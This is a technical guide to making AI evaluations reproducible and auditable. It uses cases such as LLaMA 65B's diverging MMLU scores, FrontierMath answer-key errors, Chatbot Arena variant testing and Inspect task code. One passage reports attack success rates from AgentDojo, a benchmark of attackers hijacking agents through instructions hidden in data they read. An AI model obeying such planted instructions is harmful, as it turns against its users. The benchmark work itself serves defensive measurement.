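# Building AI Evaluations That Others Can Reproduce, Audit and Compare

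## What an AI evaluation is made of and what makes its result trustworthy

An AI evaluation is a procedure that gives an AI system tasks and scores what the system does. The system may be a language model that answers questions, or an agent, which is a model joined to code that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Most published evaluations rely on a benchmark, which is a fixed, named set of tasks with a scoring method that different teams can apply to different models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers use them to choose between methods, and companies and governments consult them when deciding what to use a model for.

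Besides the model, a benchmark score depends on the wording of the questions, the software that sends them, the machine that runs an agent's commands, and the rule for marking the answers. Readers seldom see any of these.

### The two scores of LLaMA 65B

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its score for Meta's language model LLaMA 65B on the MMLU benchmark was much lower than the one Meta had published. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company's staff looked for the cause by running three harnesses on the same questions. A harness is the software that sends tasks to the model, collects the outputs, scores them and saves the results. The three were the code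 that MMLU's creators had released, Stanford University's HELM, and the leaderboard's own harness, which came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab.

| Model | MMLU authors' code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

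Falcon 40B is third of these four models under the first two harnesses and first under the last.

The prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's left out the opening line that names the subject, and it put the word "Choices" before the options. The harnesses also read the answer off the model in different ways. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The MMLU authors' code looked at the probabilities of four tokens only, A, B, C and D, and took the highest as the model's answer. HELM let the model write, and gave the point only if it wrote the right letter, so a model that preferred some unrelated word got nothing. EleutherAI's harness computed the probability of each complete option, letter and text together. For an option made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it added up

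$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

and chose the option with the largest $S$. No term in that sum can be above zero, so a long option tends to lose to a short one unless the code divides by $n$.

Because the prompt and the reading rule changed together, the table doesn't show how many of the 15 points each change accounts for. Volunteers soon rewrote EleutherAI's MMLU code to match the other two, so the 48.8% figure comes from a superseded version.

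The full-text rule did not lower every model's score. GPT-NeoX-20B did better under it, and scored near 25%, about what guessing would give, when only the letter counted. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain this pattern in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, which draws on three years of maintaining the EleutherAI harness. On an easy set of school science questions, the same model scored 72.4% when the harness compared the answers as plain text and 26.5% with lettered options. They concluded from its outputs that the model was failing to follow the lettered format. They add that if that format had been the standard when the model came out, its developers might have decided that their training data was worthless and spent months fixing the wrong thing.

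### One question from start to finish

MMLU is simple by current standards. More complex evaluations involve more choices that can affect the score. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of 43 research-level mathematics problems, and the research organisation Epoch AI keeps all but two private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes how a model is tested on these problems.

The first part of an evaluation is the task, which consists of a question, a stored reference answer and a declared answer type, often an integer or a symbolic expression. The designer must choose what form of answer to require. Two answers can mean the same thing in different words, and the best automatic tools for recognizing this are the language models being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. Benchmarks usually avoid it by restricting how a model may reply. MMLU accepts only one of four letters,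 while FrontierMath asks for a short Python function that returns the answer, so that a computer can check it.

The harness then wraps the question in a prompt. In its prompt, Epoch AI tells the model that it may think aloud and run Python, recommends a high-level plan, and warns that the Python tool doesn't save anything between calls. Such advice is part of the test, and the prompt can affect scores even on plain questions. When Biderman and colleagues gave models a harder set of science questions in two common prompt styles, switching from one style to the other raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered Falcon-7B's from 40.2% to 25.9%.

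The scaffold is the code around the model that makes it an agent: its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. In FrontierMath, the loop passes the model's Python code to a tool, returns the printed output, and repeats. It stops the conversation at 1,000,000 tokens, counting input and output, and from 660,000 it forces the model to submit an answer in its next message. A model that would have found the solution after 800,000 tokens therefore loses the point, and would score higher with a larger token budget.

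Each turn of the loop is a model call with generation settings such as temperature (how random the choice of each token is), a length limit and the reasoning effort. For this reason, Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 separately at medium, high and extra-high effort. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Every Eval Ever* that identical weights can also give different results through different providers or versions of the serving software.

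The model's Python code normally runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Epoch AI allows 30 seconds per tool call and fixes the exact version of eight mathematics libraries, but many benchmark builders do not fix versions. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that converted many agent benchmarks to a common format, found several whose published solutions failed the benchmarks' own tests. It attributes most of these failures to environments that had changed since release, for example because a package was no longer available.

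The scorer is the part of the harness that turns an output into a score. When the model submits a function, the scorer runs it for at most 30 seconds and gives one point or zero. A model that submits nothing also gets zero, so the total does not distinguish wrong answers from exhausted budgets. Scorers can also have bugs. The Harbor team had to make eleven corrections to the DA-Code benchmark's scoring script before the benchmark's own reference outputs got full marks.

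Aggregation turns the points into a percentage. With 41 private problems, each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points. When a benchmark has parts of unequal size, the result depends on whether the average is taken over questions or over parts. If a model gets 50% on 900 questions in one subject and 90% on 100 questions in another, averaging over questions gives 54%, while averaging the two subject scores gives 70%. Biderman and colleagues note that this choice changes MMLU scores by several points and that papers often do not report it.

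The last step is the report. Since June 2026, "FrontierMath Tier 4" can mean either of two versions with different problems, so the name alone doesn't identify which problems were used. Reports often omit more basic details. Biderman and colleagues could only infer which prompt style the developers of several well-known models had used for one benchmark. They tried the candidate styles to see which one gave the published scores.

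A run is one execution of all this on one model with one set of settings. It produces a file called the evaluation log. In a good harness, the log contains the settings, software versions, scores and errors, along with a transcript of everything the model received, wrote and did on each task.

### Four requirements that can come apart

People who did not produce an evaluation result can use it if the evaluation is transparent, modular, reproducible and auditable. An evaluation is transparent if readers can see how the evaluators got the result and what they left out. It is modular if someone can replace one part without changing the others. It is reproducible if another team with the same materials gets the same result within a stated margin. It is auditable if an outsider can trace a reported conclusion back to evidence and test it.

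Publishing code and data does not guarantee that others can reproduce a result. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers about language models from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 came with code and data that seemed complete, but 13 of those were unfit to run. The team got the other five working, ran them repeatedly, and could not fully reproduce any of them. Two seemed partly reproducible and three did not. The sample is small and covers one provider, whose models change over time.

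The opposite failure is a test that can be rerun but not checked, such as one whose harness saves only a final percentage. A case from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) shows what such a harness would hide. HAL tested nine models on an airline customer-service benchmark under two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and one general. On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the general scaffold trailed by 13 points. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to the scorer, which ran only when a conversation formally ended. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and quit without triggering that ending, so the scorer ran on 51% of its conversations, against 98% for the other scaffold. The harness stored the rest as failures. When Liu scored the missing conversations by the benchmark's own rule, the general scaffold rose from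 30% to 43% and the two were level.

Anyone who reran HAL's code would have encountered the same fault and, most likely, got the same 13-point difference. Liu could find the fault because HAL publishes its agents' full records. The corrected result also needs careful reading, because most of the gain came from tasks where the right outcome is an unchanged database. An agent can pass these by doing nothing, though the rule gives every scaffold the same credit for that. On tasks that require a change, the general scaffold's score rose from 28% to 33%.

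A modular harness, built from replaceable parts, lets investigators separate the causes of a difference in results. With one, an investigator of the LLaMA discrepancy could have kept EleutherAI's prompt, changed only the rule for reading answers, and measured how much each contributed. A company can have a modular harness without making it public.

### Rerun, reproduction, replication and replay

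People who "check" a result may be doing any of four things.

| | Who does it | With what | Model called again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Anyone, often the original team | The same evaluation | Yes |
| Reproduction | Another team | The original team's materials | Yes |
| Replication | Another team | Materials it developed itself | Yes |
| Replay | Anyone who has the records | Saved outputs and logs | No |

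The definitions of reproduction and replication follow the ACM, the main professional society for computing, which awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. Older papers may use the two words the other way round, as the ACM did until it swapped them to match the rest of science (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Usage still varies. Angermeir and colleagues treat the words as interchangeable. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluation as reproducible if its authors recorded enough provenance (who ran what, when, with which versions) for others to repeat it, whereas the ACM's definition also requires them to get the same result.

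Replay requires the fewest resources of the four, but it doesn't work when the problem itself was misstated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the organisation found faults in two problems in January 2026. One fault was in the scorer, so Epoch AI scored the saved answers again, and five entries gained a point. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI had to run models again on the corrected problem. It reran only those that had scored above 10% on the tier, which was sensible but leaves a small chance that a weaker model missed a point it could have earned.

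Replaying an agent's run also requires restoring the environment in which it acted. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and executed the recorded code again without calling a model. They checked whether each replay produced the same printed output, database changes and verdict as the original. Under the settings they reconstructed from the original runs, 42 of the 71 matched on all three. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did. Most of the difference came from the printed expiry times of login tokens. The verdict alone matched in 70 runs under either setup, and the remaining run was unmeasured. A report that runs were replayed therefore means little unless it states what was restored and what was compared.

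### A reproducible score can be wrong

None of this ensures that a test is valid, meaning that it measures what its makers claim. The first version of FrontierMath is a clear example. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers finished in June with a higher count. Of the 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12. It puts the old version's error rate at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4.

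If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets zero. Better reproducibility would only make that wrong score more stable, whether the same team reruns the evaluation or another team runs it with the same materials.

Epoch AI allows for this when it combines old FrontierMath scores with those from other benchmarks. If a share $e$ of the problems is faulty, the highest attainable score is taken to be $1-e$, and the corrected score is

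$$s' = \frac{s}{1-e}$$

so that 40% on the old Tiers 1–3 becomes 0.40/0.57, or about 70%. The formula assumes that faulty problems never give a point, which fails if a model happens to make the same mistake as the answer key. It does get the direction right. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), scores on the corrected version were higher across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Someone who had used the old scores to decide which model was better at mathematics was mostly safe. Someone who had used them to judge how much mathematics AI could do was badly misled.

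MMLU has the same problem on a smaller scale. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models. On 69 questions, all twelve models agreed on an answer that the key marked wrong. The key was at fault in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve. Looking for such questions is not enough to clean a benchmark, since this method missed 51 of 85 errors that an earlier expert review had found. HELM and the MMLU authors' code gave LLaMA 65B nearly identical scores, 63.7% and 63.6%, but both used the same partly faulty key.

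Even with a perfect answer key, a test may not measure what people want to know. Most people care less about a model's score on four-option exam questions than about the ability those questions stand for, or how the model will behave in use. Biderman and colleagues complain that the builders of models and benchmarks have largely ignored the long debate about whether test scores predict these things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, asks auditors for reproducible results, so that oversight bodies can inspect the auditors' own work, and for separate evidence that the tests measure what they are meant to measure and reflect real conditions of use.

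### Why it takes effort to get there

Loose evaluation practice can do harm because people use the scores to judge whether a model is fit for release and whether it needs particular rules. Batzner and colleagues cite the EU's AI Act as a law that calls for reproducible risk assessments.

Most evaluation scores come from model developers, who benefit from high ones. Biderman and colleagues call evaluations "advertisements", and developers need them to justify investment and win customers. A developer can choose flattering tasks or prompts, or report a single lucky run, without reporting a false number. Outsiders who might correct a misleading result have to pay for access, and they cannot access some models at all. Developers can also have a stake in the benchmark itself. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which Epoch AI discloses. These incentives are a reason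 to want evidence that does not depend on the developer's word, though they do not prove manipulation.

Shared harnesses were the first practical answer. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness made it possible to run many benchmarks on many models from one code base, so a paper could identify its method by naming a task and a software version. Its maintainers settle disputed details by looking first at what model developers agree on, partly because outsiders often cannot rerun the developers' models and have to copy their set-up to compare results at all. This makes results more comparable, but it lets the people with the most at stake set the convention. Stanford's HELM applied a stricter standard of uniformity. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes how the team responded to the confusion over MMLU by using the same prompts for every model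 except Claude, publishing every raw prompt and prediction, and setting its scores beside the developers' own. Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute released in 2024, can also run agents and is built from replaceable parts.

The three harnesses save their results in incompatible formats. Batzner and colleagues propose a common format. They explain such gaps by describing evaluation infrastructure as a public good, which every developer, researcher and regulator needs but none has enough incentive to build alone.

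## Stating the claim and the scoring rule before the run

An evaluation usually begins with a claim that someone hopes to publish, such as "model A is better than model B at fixing software bugs". This claim doesn't specify the version of each model, the computing time allowed, the tasks, or the scoring method. Evaluators who settle these details after seeing the scores can choose ones that favour the answer they wanted, often without noticing. If they write the details down before the run, readers can compare the result with the plan.

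### What to write down

Evaluators first state the claim they want to test, which can be a score (model A solves 62% of the tasks), a threshold (A solves fewer than 20%, so company policy requires no extra safeguards), a winner (A does best of five models) or a full ranking. These claims need different amounts of evidence. A score of 62% that might be off by four points is too imprecise to show that A solves more than 60%, but it clearly shows that A solves more than 20%. Showing that A is the best of five models takes only four comparisons, one with each other model. Ranking all five takes ten, and the ranking can be wrong if any two models are close.

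The other entries fix how the evaluators will get from the models to the claim. The examples in this table are invented.

| Entry | Example | What evaluators could otherwise do later |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and reasoning effort | Switch to a newer version halfway |
| Budget | 500,000 tokens and two hours per task | Raise the limit for a model that nearly finished |
| Exclusions | Drop tasks whose own reference solution fails | Drop tasks that a favoured model failed |
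| Failed runs | Repeat once if the evaluators' server crashed; otherwise score zero | Decide case by case |
| Aggregation | Average three attempts per task, then average the tasks | Try several averages and choose one |

An evaluation needs a rule for scoring failed runs, even when there are few of them. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct published evaluation results from public records. For a hacking benchmark of 78 tasks, they found two complete scores and a Gemini run that had stopped after 42 tasks. Counting the other 36 tasks as failures would invent results, and leaving them out would mean Gemini was scored on a different test from the other two. Without a declared rule or task-by-task results, Qin and Tong could not rank the three. Another benchmark in the study, for automated machine-learning software, had a rule that gives any missing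 result the score of a predictor that always gives the same answer.

The rule for combining repeated attempts into a score can change what the score means. Suppose two agents attempt every task five times. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of success on each attempt at each task, while the steady agent always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 70%. If one success in five is enough to pass a task, the erratic agent scores 99.8%, but if all five attempts must succeed, it scores 17%. The steady agent scores 70% under either rule. Researchers at Princeton University point out in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that developers can work on a fixed set of failures, but not on failures that change from run to run, and that average accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

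Their comment concerned draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), titled *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's first practice is to define the objectives of the evaluation, and its second is to select benchmarks that meet them. Designing the test procedure comes after both. Adoption of the guidance is voluntary.

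NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, completed the other official text, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July. It still refers readers to NIST's January draft. It asks evaluators to state why they are testing, give a working definition of what they want to measure, and list what that definition leaves out, all before they develop or run anything. It also asks them to aggregate results according to the test's purpose, with averages for typical performance and worst cases for risk. Its main audience is outside evaluators who use existing tests. It does not cover agent evaluations, although the network considers many of the practices relevant to them.

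### A common scaffold or the best setup for each model

Evaluators who compare several models also have to decide whether to run them all in the same way. NAAIMES separates how answers are scored from how the models generate them. The scoring should be the same for every model, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the marking. The generation method can be the same or different, depending on the claim.

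If evaluators test models A and B with the same scaffold and prompts, and A scores higher, they can say that A did better in that setup. This is the right claim for a company that already has a scaffold and wants to know which model to use in it. It doesn't establish that A is more capable, since the scaffold's developers may have built it with A and tuned it to how A behaves.

If the evaluators instead tune the setup for each model, they can say how well each model did after a stated amount of tuning. Safety assessments often need this claim, because someone who wants to misuse a model will look for prompts that work. The result is closer to a lower bound than to a measurement of the model's limit, because another team might find a better setup. Comparing two models this way is fair only if evaluators put similar effort into tuning each setup, so the plan should give each model the same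 number of tuning runs or the same budget.

The choice of design can greatly change the measured gap between two models. In Biderman and colleagues' test of two prompt styles, Mixtral-8x7B leads Falcon-7B by 16.5 points if both models get the first style, by 55.4 if both get the second, and by 41.1 if each gets the style that suits it. All three designs support the claim that Mixtral does better, but a claim about the size of its lead needs to state which design was used.

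A team that adjusts prompts while watching the final test scores will end up with prompts fitted to those particular questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work, and recommends splitting the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the tuning is over. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, they leave only 20 to 30 for the reported score, so each task is worth between three and five percentage points. Evaluators who want to make a claim about best performance should check before they start that they have enough tasks to support it.

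### One set of outcomes, two rankings

Different scoring rules can give different results for the same models, tasks and outputs. Qin and Tong show this with AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. They applied five rules for computing the attack success rate to the recorded outcomes for three models. Lower rates are better.

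| Rule for the attack success rate (%) | Status | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule: pool the runs in the published version | Admitted | 1.113 | 20.827 | 27.186 |
| Pool all available runs | Admitted | 1.113 | 14.120 | 27.186 |
| Average over task groups, shared runs only | Disputed | 1.473 | 26.731 | 30.665 |
| Count only runs in which the agent completed the user's task | Disputed | 1.316 | 32.000 | 19.745 |
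| Take the worst task group | Disputed | 3.810 | 66.667 | 57.143 |

Claude comes first under every rule. Gemini beats GPT-4o-mini under the published rule, but loses to it when the score includes only runs that completed the user task.

Gemini's published percentage matches 131 successful attacks in 629 runs, and its percentage for all available runs matches 134 in 949. The 320 extra runs therefore contained only three successful attacks, which is why pooling them makes Gemini look safer. The reversal instead occurs because attacks on Gemini succeeded more often when it also completed the user's task, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded less often when it did. Gemini is therefore the better choice for someone concerned with how often attacks work, but those who worry about attacks going unnoticed because the user got what they wanted might prefer GPT-4o-mini.

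Qin and Tong's summary describes both rules as documented, but their detailed record lists the rule about completed tasks as their own proposal and marks it as disputed. The full ranking never changes under the two rules they included in their main analysis. AgentDojo's published ranking is therefore not wrong, but it covers only one question about attacks, and readers with a different question may need a different ranking.

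A general method lies behind the table. Let $D$ be the frozen evidence, which means the saved outputs and whatever else the scoring needs. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of scoring rules that the reviewers admit, and let $V(f;D)$ be the result of applying one rule $f$ to the evidence. The claim $q$ is a question about that result, such as "which model comes first?". The set of answers that the evidence allows is

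$$\mathcal{I}_q(D,\mathcal{F}) = \{\, q(V(f;D)) : f \in \mathcal{F} \,\}$$

The method is to apply every admitted rule to the same evidence, answer the same question under each one, and collect the different answers. If there is only one answer, the evidence settles the claim under those rules. For AgentDojo with all five rules, "who wins?" has one answer and "what is the full ranking?" has two. Of the three pairwise comparisons, the two that involve Claude have the same result under every rule.

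Adding a rule to $\mathcal{F}$ can add answers but never remove one, so a coarse claim can hold under a long list of rules when a finer claim doesn't. But whoever draws up the list has a lot of power. Qin and Tong tested three versions of a search method on scientific papers and found that one version won under all five scoring measures they had selected. They then tried 25 combinations of measure and cut-off (how many of the top search results count), and each version came first under at least one. They present this as an exploration and don't argue that all 25 combinations are reasonable. People have to judge which ones are, because there is no formula for it, and their choice is more credible if they make it before they know who benefits.

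Scoring rules that nobody disputes can still produce different winners. TheAgentCompany tests agents on office work in a simulated company, and its documentation includes results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 34 tasks. Haiku led by 36.3% to 21.6% when agents got partial credit for completed steps, but Sonnet led by five tasks to four when only finished tasks counted. Any claim that one of the models won therefore needs to state the scoring rule in the same sentence.

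### How many published claims can others replay?

The method depends on the old evidence, which often nobody can obtain. Qin and Tong measured how often this happens in Inspect Evals, a large community collection of evaluations for the Inspect harness. They used the collection as it stood at one commit (a saved state of its code) and found 129 candidates. They excluded five under rules set in advance. They had already audited one of these, AgentDojo, and the other four depended on downloads whose contents could change. For each of the remaining 124, they asked whether public evidence was enough to reconstruct a published claim without rerunning any model.

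It was enough for 14, and they stopped at 110. Seven of the stops came from a separate random draw of ten evaluations, of which three could be replayed. The other 103 came from the main review, which recorded the first thing missing in each case:

| First thing missing | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Evidence tied to a definite version of the source or the outputs | 47 |
| Saved outputs from several models on the same tasks | 35 |
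| Saved decisions of a judging model | 9 |
| Something else, such as a rule for missing results | 12 |

A stop does not mean that the benchmark is bad. Most of these evaluations came with code for the tasks and the scoring, and many will run today. A stop also does not prove that the evidence is lost, since Qin and Tong searched only the collection and the papers, documentation and data linked from it, and a developer may hold the records privately. The result covers one collection on one date and is not an estimate for the wider field. Inspect Evals is also mainly for running evaluations, so it is an unlikely place to find complete archives of old results. However, the missing material is sometimes small. MMIU has 25.5 gigabytes of data, but a replay would need only a file of each model's answers with question numbers and version details.

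For a company choosing a model this month, a fresh run by an independent team is more useful than a replay. It tests the current model on working code, and it can expose a lucky result, which a replay can't do because it starts from the same outputs.

A fresh run cannot settle what the old evidence supported, however. If it gives a lower score, the original evaluators may have made a mistake, the provider may have changed the model, or the judging model may be different. Qin and Tong therefore treated new outputs as a new $D$ and kept the 110 stops in their count instead of filling the gaps with fresh runs. Replay matters most when someone has already acted on a claim, for example by releasing a model, and an outsider wants to know whether the evidence justified it. By then the provider may have withdrawn the model, which makes a fresh run impossible. A written claim and scoring rule help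 with both replays and fresh runs, because a team that runs the test again also needs to know which result would count as agreement.

### Picking the best of many runs

A plan also protects against selective reporting, which means publishing the favourable results and leaving out the others.

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, all equally good, and tests each one. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, which is the typical size of its chance error. Some variants get lucky and some unlucky, and the developer publishes the highest score. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the published score exceeds the true one on average by

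$$m_N \times \text{standard error}$$

where $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws $m_N$ is about 1.54, so the score is about 3 points too high.

| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess in the best score (points) | 0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The excess is smaller if the developer tests all the variants on the same questions, since an easy set raises all their scores together. It disappears if the developer retests the best variant on new questions and reports only the new score. The same arithmetic applies to a researcher who tries ten prompts or ten ways of excluding tasks.

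The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking now called Arena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased variants there. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. The site published ratings only for models that developers released, so a developer could keep the best variant and drop the others. Singh and colleagues did not have the private scores, so they could not say how much Meta had gained.

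In a small experiment, the researchers submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that many of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

The operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. They denied any secret policy or favoured treatment, citing rules published in March 2024, and said any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. They also promised that a future policy would state explicitly that all developers may test several variants, which suggests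 that the old one had not made this clear.

The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. These cannot both describe the same simulation, and LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Neither is a good estimate of what a real developer gained. In its own analysis, LMArena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

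As a rough check, the ratings of the identical copies have margins of about 21 points, which imply a standard error near 11 if read as 95% intervals. By the formula above, the higher-rated of two identical copies would then gain about 6 points on average, and the highest-rated of 27 about 22. LMArena's figure of 11 points fits a standard error of about 5, which a developer would have after collecting more votes. The operators are right that the gap between the copies was noise, but a developer who chooses the highest of many ratings benefits from that noise. They are also right that part of any gain is real when the variants differ in quality, and that new votes reduce the part due to luck.

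LMArena has since changed its rules. In May 2025, it began to mark a released model's rating as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel (LMArena, 2025). Under the later policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the rating of any model that was first tested anonymously is marked as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for the permanent publication of every score and a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. New votes correct the rating of the released model, but readers still don't learn how many other variants the developer tried.

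Developers can choose which benchmarks to report, as well as which variants. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent reports from some of the largest AI developers and found little explanation of why they had chosen the benchmarks they reported, or whether they had run others without reporting them. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether the reported scores are representative or flattering.

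### Registering the plan

Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials, where companies hid evidence that a drug didn't work or had side effects. Most jurisdictions now require researchers to register their methods and planned analysis before a trial starts. Many journals and funders in psychology and other sciences require or encourage the same practice, called preregistration.

Carro and colleagues propose preregistration for AI evaluations. A team sets its goals, designs the evaluation and writes a project plan, then registers all of this before it runs anything. The team can still change the plan, for example by dropping a task it finds to be broken halfway through, as long as it records the change and the reason. Readers can then judge whether the change fixed a real problem or merely suited the team. The team can also report the score with and without the change to help them decide.

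*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a more detailed template. Researchers who use it commit to exact model identifiers, generation settings and prompt wording. They also disclose any pilot runs and separate the analyses that test a prediction from those that explore the data.

Registration is easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and leaves traces, but a researcher can run a whole benchmark in an afternoon, see the result and then register a "plan" to obtain it. For studies that use a language model as a research tool, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes finishing the procedure on current models, registering it, and running the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers then can't see the results before they register, because the model doesn't exist yet. This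 protection is only partial. Of six models released after registration, four still had at least one configuration that would produce a result chosen in advance, and some configurations that produced the chosen result on one model also did so on the next.

This remedy doesn't fit a developer testing its own model, because the developer has the model before anyone else. Outside evaluators can do something similar by finishing the plan before they get access. NAAIMES describes preregistration as a best practice in which the team writes, reviews and approves the experiments and a draft of the report before it starts to set up the model for testing.

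Practice has lagged behind the advice. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration, and cited a survey in which researchers from other fields said preregistration had made their projects longer and more stressful, though they recommended it overall. AI evaluation has a complication that most of those fields don't, because a team that tunes prompts to get each model's best performance cannot know the final prompts in advance. The team can still register the number of tuning runs, the tasks it will tune on and when it will freeze the prompts, and avoid looking at the final tasks until then.

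## Dividing the evaluation software into replaceable parts

An evaluation plan may call for testing one model in two scaffolds, or two models in the same scaffold. A script written for a single paper often needs a rewrite to do either, because the prompt, the model call and the scoring are all in one function. A modular harness separates these parts and specifies what each one passes to the next.

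### One task in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designed Inspect around a unit called a task. AISI's *Tasks* describes it as a recipe with at least a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver is whatever produces the answer, from a single model call to a full agent, so in an agent evaluation it is the scaffold. This sketch defines a small hacking test in which an agent has to find a secret string, called a flag:

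```python
from inspect_ai.scorer import includes
from inspect_ai.tool import bash
from inspect_ai.dataset import json_dataset
from inspect_ai.agent import react
from inspect_ai import Task, task

@task
def find_flag():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("challenges.json"),  # instructions and correct flags
        solver=react(tools=[bash(timeout=180)]),  # the scaffold
        sandbox="docker",                         # where commands are carried out
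        scorer=includes(),                        # is the flag in the answer?
        message_limit=50,
    )
```

The dataset has one row per challenge, with an input (the instructions) and a target (the correct flag). Inspect gives the input to the solver, along with a function for calling the model. The solver here is a built-in loop that lets the model run shell commands until it submits an answer. AISI explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the model's commands. The scorer then compares the answer with the target, and Inspect writes the whole exchange to a log.

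The task doesn't name a model. The evaluator does that when starting a run, and can replace the solver in the same way:

```
inspect eval flags.py --model provider/model-a
inspect eval flags.py --model provider/model-b
inspect eval flags.py --model provider/model-a --solver=other_agent
```

The first two runs differ only in the model. The first and the last differ only in the solver.

| Part | What it receives | What it passes on | How an evaluator replaces it |
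|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A file of questions | An input and a target | In code |
| Solver or agent | The input and access to the model | The conversation and final answer | `--solver` |
| Model interface | Messages and generation settings | The model's reply | `--model` |
| Sandbox | Commands | Printed output and changed files | `--sandbox` |
| Scorer | The final answer and the target | A score | In code, or afterwards on a saved log |

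Replacing the scorer gives the cleanest comparison because evaluators can apply a new scorer to an old log. Both scorers then score the same answers, so any difference in the results comes from the scoring. Comparing models or solvers requires new answers, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

Replacing a solver can also change more than the evaluator intends. In an example from AISI's documentation, the default solver is a plain tool loop, and the alternative is an agent that may make three attempts at each challenge. If the agent scored higher, the extra attempts alone could explain the difference. An evaluator who wants to compare the two loops should first set the number of attempts to one. Replacing a solver can also remove something the task needs, such as a step that prepares files in the sandbox. Inspect lets the task's author put such steps in a separate setup part, which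 runs no matter which solver the evaluator chooses.

Settings need similar care because Inspect accepts them from several places. A value in a settings file overrides one in the task, and a value in the command overrides both. Inspect looks for the settings file in the current folder and then in the folders above it, so two people can run the same command in different folders and test a model at different temperatures. To prevent this, a team can export a run's actual settings from its log and start the next run from that file.

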